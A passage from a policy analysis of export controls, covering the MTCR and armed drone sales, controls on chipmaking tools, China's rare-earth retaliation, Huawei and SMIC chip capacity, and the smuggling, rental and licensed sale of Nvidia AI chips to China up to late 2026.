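*Who's prone to drone?* (2022), a statistical study by the same three political scientists, comes closer to isolating China's effect. They tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain the weapons, which the researchers attribute to China's arrival as a seller. Nine of China's 11 buyers were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones. This is consistent with China supplying governments that the United States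 would not. But the Arab uprisings also began in 2011, and they and the wars that followed gave many of the same governments new reasons to want armed drones.

Turkey does not fit the usual description of backfill because it belongs to the regime. Its TB2 drone carries about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold, so Turkey can sell it widely. CSIS blames the regime's restrictions for Ukraine flying Turkish rather than American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. It also argues that American refusals spurred the drone and missile industries of Turkey, Israel and South Korea and opened the market to China. This is plausible for Turkey, which developed its own armed drones after failing to get American ones, but Israel was making drones before the regime existed.

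The regime is probably blamed too much for American refusals to export drones. The older Predator carried only about 200 kilograms, yet the United States was also reluctant to export armed versions of it. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the United States was still withholding large drones from Ukraine in 2025 for fear that Russia would capture the technology. The United States would have had that concern even without the regime.

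### Whether refusal kept out the best drones

The buyers who had been refused got aircraft that were good enough to attack forces with weak air defences, and the Emirates used theirs in Yemen and Libya. These aircraft were less capable than the Reaper, which carries more than three times as much as a Wing Loong II. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit for missions, because of maintenance problems. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year.

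Saudi Arabia had flown Chinese drones for years when it asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025. An order that large may also have been meant to please Washington, but a government satisfied with its Chinese drones would have had little military reason to place it. Refusing to sell therefore seems to have kept the best armed drones out of several countries for about a decade, though those countries still obtained other armed drones. Buyers of AI may face a similar choice between a restricted American model and a somewhat less capable Chinese open-weight one.

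The benefit to the United States of denying the better aircraft is less clear. The regime was meant to stop the delivery of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the Congressional Research Service cites two RAND reports that played down the danger of drones delivering them. The Reaper has also become less valuable. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2020 that drones of its generation were slow and fairly easy to shoot down, and the Houthis in Yemen have since destroyed many of them. Meanwhile, some of China's customers are trying to become producers, and Serbia and Pakistan have said they intend to use their Chinese purchases to start their own programmes.

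### American reinterpretations and the regime in 2026

In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The proposal would have covered the Reaper but excluded cruise missiles. Ford, who was then still in office, recounts that members discussed the idea at five technical meetings and two plenaries without reaching consensus. In July 2020 the United States adopted the speed threshold on its own.

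Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because a presumption of denial, like the presumption of innocence, can be overcome. He also thought that refusing to sell low-risk drones left the market to the least responsible suppliers. The change had a commercial motive too, as American arms manufacturers had lobbied for it for years (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rule for drones could make it easier to justify loosening it for conventionally armed missiles.

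American policy has since moved partly in that direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports the way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, the comparison that the Reagan administration had rejected. According to ThePrint, this made sales possible to the Emirates and to Eastern European countries that had struggled to buy the best American drones. One American official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Backfill was thus one reason the regime's leading member decided to sell what it had once pressed others to deny, and the other members could not overrule its interpretation.

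The regime still has 35 members in 2026. India was the last to join, in June 2016, two years after it flew its own cryogenic engine. Italy had blocked its application in 2015, during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had accused of killing fishermen. China applied in 2004, as Madhyamam reported in 2016, and its application is still pending. SIPRI suggests that members review the application in the hope of bringing Chinese export controls closer to the common lists. Every member, including Russia, would have to consent to any decision.

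Russia, an MTCR member, has become a customer of the states the regime was meant to contain. It has used North Korean missiles in Ukraine, and in May 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), condemned Iran for supplying Russia with ballistic missiles and drones. The MTCR guidelines restrict members' exports, but not their purchases of missiles from outsiders.

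## Chipmaking tools and China's own AI chips

The machines that produce advanced chips are easier to withhold than armed drones because far fewer countries can make them. Many countries can build slow unmanned aircraft, so China could sell armed ones to buyers the United States had turned away. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most precise chipmaking machines and has never shipped one to China. A few governments can therefore deny China machines it cannot buy elsewhere, though China is the world's largest market for chipmaking tools.

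### The chokepoints, from design to fabrication

An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and engineers need specialised software to lay them out. Three companies dominate that market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. In May 2025 the US government ordered them to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order in July as part of a trade truce. Software is a weaker chokepoint than machinery because customers can keep using the copies they have, though without updates.

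Lithography machines print a chip's design by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The narrowest line they can print is roughly 0.3 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The best deep-ultraviolet machines, called immersion machines because the light passes through water, use light of 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 40 nanometres wide. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, which reduces the width to about 12 nanometres.

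A factory without EUV can still make finer lines by printing each layer in several passes. Despite the marketing names, "7-nanometre" chips have lines about 20 nanometres wide, and "5-nanometre" chips about 15. In principle, two passes are enough for 7-nanometre chips and four for 5-nanometre chips. But each pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before, so costs rise and more chips fail.

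Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch them away and inspect the result. The leading makers of these machines are the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Chinese toolmakers are more competitive here than in lithography, especially in etching.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, including Nvidia's. No single government controls all these stages. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more.

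### How three governments came to act together

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The Wassenaar list already covered EUV, so ASML needed a Dutch export licence, which the Dutch government let lapse in 2019 after American lobbying. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, calls EUV the clearest example of controls that worked. Feith, a former National Security Council official, advocates strict controls, but a better example is hard to find.

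In October 2022 the United States went much further, on its own. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and required a licence for almost anything going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. The rule defined the factory's chips as advanced if they were processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. An American official conceded to Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

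Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to join in January 2023, but neither government published the terms. Both then wrote national rules that did not name China. The Dutch government relied on an EU provision that lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security reasons. The Japanese government relied on a 1949 trade law.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
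| Main controls on tools | Many types, since October 2022 | EUV since before 2019, newer immersion machines since September 2023, two older models since September 2024 | 23 types, since July 2023 |
| Destination | China and other named countries | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with easier licences for friendly countries |
| Licence needed for citizens' work at advanced Chinese factories | Yes | No | No |
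| Reach over foreign-made goods | Broad | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The difference in how these countries restrict their citizens' work matters because chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. When the American rule took effect, US toolmakers pulled their staff out of several Chinese plants within days. The Dutch and Japanese governments can control spare parts and technical data that leave their territory. But a Dutch engineer who already works in China and has the parts can generally keep a machine running where the American rule would bar a US citizen from doing so.

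The three governments also disagreed about older machines. The Dutch rule of 2023 left out two immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, that can print 7-nanometre chips in several passes. That October the United States claimed control over exports of them to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing a year later, which restored its authority over its own exporter, but it could still approve sales to factories making simpler chips. Since the same machine can make both simpler and advanced chips, the exporting government depends largely on the buyer's word and on what visiting engineers notice.

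In early 2025 CSIS found that no US ally had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a restricted list, as the United States has. That June Taiwan added SMIC and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, to its list. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so a Japanese toolmaker could sell a machine that wasn't under Japanese export controls to a customer that its American competitors had to refuse. In October 2025 the US House committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. Most of this trade was legal, and American companies took part in it. Feith complains that some of them exported to China from plants outside the United States.

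### American law on goods made abroad

The United States has tried to close such gaps with the foreign direct product rule, which lets it require a licence for an item that a foreign company makes abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making it. Officials usually add a second condition on the item's destination or recipient.

The Commerce Department applied the rule to Huawei in 2020. Huawei designed its own processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Neither company was American, and the chips did not have to enter the United States. But TSMC could not run its factories without American tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September.

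In December 2024 the department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain "any amount of U.S.-origin integrated circuits". It also counted a chip as American if the factory that made it used American machines. CSIS reads this as covering effectively every chip, so a Korean machine containing one ordinary controller chip could need an American licence for export to China.

The United States exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries from this extension, but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. In the CoCom era, it had made a similar offer to Europe's neutral states, with lighter licensing for governments that adopted equivalent controls. The new offer is more threatening because American law applies to a country's exporters even if its government declines.

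The rule works quickly, as Huawei's loss of TSMC shows. It also revives a dispute from 1982, when European governments told their companies to ignore American orders about a Soviet pipeline. Because the rule is so broad, it gives foreign toolmakers a lasting incentive to avoid American parts, as satellite makers once did. They cannot do so soon, because the American share of the machinery is too large.

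CSIS found that most allies could legally control more tools and chips than they do, even without an equivalent of the American rule. They lag behind the United States partly because they are less willing to impose controls, and China has tried to influence that willingness.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and lithography machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. China announced export licensing for both in July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on chipmaking tools. In December 2024, it banned their sale to the United States, one day after new American export controls.

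In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had stopped production for lack of parts. That October, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Applications involving advanced chips would be reviewed case by case. These rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and CSIS had already noted that recent Chinese laws copied several American powers.

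The October rule was deliberately issued ten days after the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule. The Affiliates Rule automatically extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by a restricted one. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, each side suspended its new rule for a year. Feith regards the American suspension as a serious loss, because a restricted Chinese company can again buy through a subsidiary that is not itself on the restricted list.

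China has more leverage over allied governments than the Soviet Union ever had over CoCom's members, and it can apply that leverage to one government at a time. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch cooperation with the United States "will not be without consequences". In 2024, when Washington was pressing Japan to restrict servicing and further sales, Chinese officials reportedly threatened retaliation, and Toyota worried about losing access to minerals. Such threats probably help explain why allied governments control less than they could.

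Rare-earth controls have the same weakness as chip controls, because they lead customers to seek other suppliers. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, Japan financed an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. That took more than a decade, so the threat of a cutoff remains strong for now.

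### The bills and the pact of 2026

The MATCH Act, which was before the US Senate in June 2026, would push Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they refused, the United States would use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology. A second bill, the Chip EQUIP Act, would keep American factories that receive public money from using Chinese tools.

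That same month the Dutch government was lobbying Washington against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the Dutch trade minister was also in Washington to join Pax Silica, a US initiative on chip and AI supply chains. The two positions are compatible because Pax Silica requires much less of the Netherlands than the bill would.

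Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). The European Union signed in June. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the founding declaration as non-binding. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean), a defence of the initiative, lists its lack of focus and the absence of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms.

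On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed another document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026).

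The declaration does not bind any signatory to export controls. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation, with no automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The governments agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that covers know-how and production processes as well as finished goods, and promised to protect it from illicit transfer. They also proposed five working groups, including one on technology security that could eventually discuss a common control list. No such list exists yet, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

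Two of the most important suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, were not among the ten signatories. 观察者网 cites a Financial Times report that the Dutch, German and Swedish governments and the European Commission would probably sign within days, although some EU members feared that the American rules were too broad. The pact includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose ports and data centres matter for stopping leakage. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the pact an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain, which overstates what the signatories have agreed to do.

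Pax Silica may help more with minerals than with controls, because a member that can buy magnets elsewhere has less to fear from Beijing. Its funding is modest so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals and manufacturing. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. For comparison, the Pentagon invested $400 million in a single American rare-earth company in 2025.

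### What China makes and what it got from abroad

Chinese factories bought heavily before each deadline. Chinese customers accounted for 8 percent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 percent in the third, as the Dutch rules came into force. Some of those sales filled older orders, which ASML could deliver because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. The industry association SEMI put China's 2024 spending on chipmaking equipment at nearly $50 billion, over 40 percent of the world total. These machines last for many years, so they will support Chinese production long after the deadlines.

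SMIC has used its immersion machines to advance further than many Western officials expected. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. In late 2025 the analysis company TechInsights found that another Huawei phone had a chip made with a more advanced SMIC process, close to the 5-nanometre generation but less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

| Generation | TSMC in volume | SMIC in volume | Gap |
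|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, less dense | At least 5 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 | Not yet by late 2025 | At least 3 years so far |

These dates make SMIC look more capable than it is, just as first-delivery dates did for Soviet computer makers. The controls may therefore have widened the gap by more than the small amount the dates suggest. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable chips and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's.

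AI chips tend to have lower yields, meaning a smaller share of them work, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a process leaves an average of 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. The share of chips with no fatal defect is then e^(−0.2 × area), with area in square centimetres. That is 82 percent for a phone processor of one square centimetre, but only 27 percent for an AI processor of 6.5 square centimetres. Designers can salvage some defective chips by switching off the damaged sections. Even so, Huawei's reported yield on its Ascend AI processors was about 20 percent in early 2024 and close to 40 percent a year later.

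Many of the Ascend chips in use contained foreign parts. In 2024 TechInsights found that a Huawei product contained a processor die (the bare piece of silicon inside a chip) made by TSMC. TSMC had sold such dies to another Chinese company, apparently without knowing they would reach Huawei. American officials reportedly believed that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way, enough for as many as a million of its 910C chips, which use two each. Huawei had also stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024.

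This stockpile makes Huawei's own capacity hard to judge. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but some private estimates were several times higher. The estimates probably differ partly because some include chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC's dies. Feith, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 output, adjusted for quality, at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 percent of the US figure of 6.89 million. The US figure also depends on an ally, since most of those chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

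Memory may now limit Huawei as much as processors do. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, had about 4 percent of the world market in 2025. It was preparing to produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix had introduced in 2022. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next series, the Ascend 950, would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. If Huawei can make that memory in quantity, the 950 will be the first Ascend series that does not depend on stockpiled foreign memory.

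The 950 is already in commercial use. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the software was already handling a large volume of live user traffic. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives speeds for one version of the chip, the 950DT. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (word fragments), the median wait for the first token of an answer was 0.28 seconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second.

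Those are good speeds for a commercial service. But answering users is easier than training a frontier model, because fewer chips have to work together and one chip's failure interrupts much less. Feith notes that the first 950 chip, the 950PR, still trails Nvidia's H100 of 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Software has improved faster than hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

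In the longer term, China hopes to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should need less time because it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it, but it still has to match the German mirrors and lasers that ASML depends on.

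A working Chinese EUV machine in 2028 to 2030 would arrive 9 to 11 years after SMIC's original order was due. That is a long delay for a supplier regime, and longer than most estimates of what CoCom achieved. But the delay applies to the machine, and SMIC has been making useful chips without it in the meantime.

### Whether the controls spurred self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chip companies and toolmakers the protected market they needed. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, but its factories preferred foreign tools and its internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better. The *Made in China 2025* plan aimed to meet 40 percent of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2020, but the research company IC Insights put the actual figure at about 16 percent. Once Chinese companies could no longer count on foreign suppliers,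 they had to buy from local ones and help them improve. Revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, grew about sevenfold between 2019 and 2024.

Huawei and DeepSeek fit this argument well. Shan and Patel describe a trade between DeepSeek, which cannot buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips. DeepSeek's engineers have therefore spent time making Huawei's Ascend chips work, time they would probably otherwise have spent on Nvidia's. 凤凰网 likewise treats the US trade blacklisting of Huawei in 2019 as the moment when Chinese technology companies understood how exposed they were.

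Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable export controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance in chips anyway. The dates support him on the government's intentions. China set up a national chip fund of about $20 billion in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in 2018, before either the listing or the controls. Similarly, Sunway TaihuLight's builders were working on Chinese processors well before the United States cut off Intel's sales.

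His examples are less helpful for judging whether the controls sped up China's progress. Chinese battery and solar companies did not have to displace a foreign leader like Nvidia or ASML that their own customers preferred. Beijing also protected some of them by subsidising, for several years, only electric cars with approved batteries, which were mostly Chinese. If that protection helped them, American controls could have helped Chinese chip companies in the same way.

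China's behaviour since the United States relaxed its chip policy suggests that Beijing would now protect its chip industry even if the United States lifted its controls. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, but none had reached China by April 2026. Feith thinks one reason may be that some officials want Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei. Reuters also reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of any new capacity. Relaxing the controls would therefore not restore the market that American companies had in 2018. No one can know whether Beijing would have gone this far if the controls had never been imposed, but its earlier plans set targets without shutting out foreign suppliers in this way.

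Denying China Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while denying SMIC tools limits how many chips Huawei can sell them. The protected-market argument is therefore strong against a policy that blocks chips but allows tools, which is roughly what the coalition did during the buying rush of 2023 and 2024. It is much weaker against the ban on EUV, because Huawei no longer lacks buyers. Chinese AI companies complain openly that they cannot get enough chips. Huawei's output now depends on yields, memory and chipmaking tools, so more protection would add little to its sales.

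## Smuggled, rented and licensed AI chips

Huawei cannot make enough AI chips for Chinese developers, who have made up part of the shortfall with Nvidia chips. They have bought some from smugglers, rented others in foreign data centres and bought those that the US government licenses for sale to China. Smuggling breaks American law but not Chinese law. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) shows middlemen and repair shops in China treating banned chips as ordinary merchandise. Renting was largely legal until November 2026. The US government chose to allow the licensed sales, though it presses Japan and the Netherlands to hold back chipmaking tools.

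### How many chips smugglers have moved

In April 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling. Because chips differ in speed, she counts in H100-equivalents. Analysts calculate these by dividing a chip's peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Indictments and press investigations pointed to diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Juniewicz put the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000.

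The documented chips alone would equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied some 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's AI compute at the bottom of the range, 35 percent at the median (which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rounds to a third) and 57 percent at the top. The lowest estimate would mean that the policy mostly works despite serious smuggling, while the highest would mean that smuggling was China's main source of AI compute.

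CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They combined the listings data with press reports in a probabilistic model. CNAS describes that data as patchy and probably unreliable. The listings may overstate supply, because several middlemen may advertise the same chips or chips they don't have. They may also miss sales to large Chinese companies, which don't need to buy on public marketplaces.

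As a separate check, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian authorities but have much less reason to deceive Chinese ones. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss. If an H100 and its share of a server cost $35,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s with their share of servers.

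Smuggling probably supplied a large share of China's compute, which the controls are meant to limit. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of smuggled chips' share of the world's stock of AI chips, which is about 3 percent by Epoch's median estimate.

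### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed inquiry

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November 2026 that the US government had charged seventeen people in six investigations since January 2025 with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in all four cases it examines.

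In one case, a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. It announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese buyers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If the allegation is true, the scheme moved several times as much as the Texas defendants did. A few cases this large could account for much of the total smuggled, so estimates based on known cases can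 change sharply when prosecutors find another.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Renting them out from a data centre in Southeast Asia could be legal, but sending them to China without a licence would be a crime. Investigators suspect that some of them went to China.

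According to the official chronology in the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The reason for the case's transfer is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites a New York Times account, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and claimed to have permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". By 1 December 2026, prosecutors had not publicly charged anyone at Megaspeed.

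### Renting a chip that one may not import

A Chinese company that wants to train a model on chips it cannot legally bring into China can rent them abroad. It might sign a contract with the owner of a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and training data there over the network, and download the finished weights. The chips stay in Malaysia, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. American law required a licence to ship the chips to China, but generally not to let a Chinese customer log in to them elsewhere.

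Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that this applies even if the recipient is in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy these chips, although it could rent them from another company in Malaysia.

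Even this distinction became unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and that May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Some exporters seem to have concluded that the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies had taken advantage of this apparent lapse to acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance saying that the requirement had remained in force. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres continue using the chips they had, but did not define the term, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out.

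Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Rental at least leaves the supplier some control, because the operator can find out who the customer is and end the contract, much as the American appointee at India's weather centre could keep other users off the Cray. But ending a contract does not retrieve a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

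### Licensed sales from April 2025 to November 2026

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below a control that began at 2,400. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than the standard H100, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

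On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence after all, but it reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to the trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July over suspicions that the H20 contained a hidden means of remote access, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s from August to October.

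Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China went much further, since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS implemented it in January 2026 with a rule that allows case-by-case review of applications for chips up to about the H200's level. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Buyers have to screen for unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment.

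Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, so Washington could charge a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country on their way to China.

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in January that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold its chips freely, as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

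Kessler told Congress in July that the quantity of chips shipped so far was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent became public in August, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

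Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says the company gave no reason. Reuters had also reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import.

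These figures are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries but is far below the 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Most of the stored chips may be stock that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. If the figure is right, those chips nearly equal Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the main barrier to moving the chips to the mainland is probably getting Beijing's permission.

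Two days after Nvidia's announcement, Mast published the licence records. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. So for most of 2026, Beijing restricted legal sales of the H200 more tightly than Washington did.

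### Whether Washington defected or bargained

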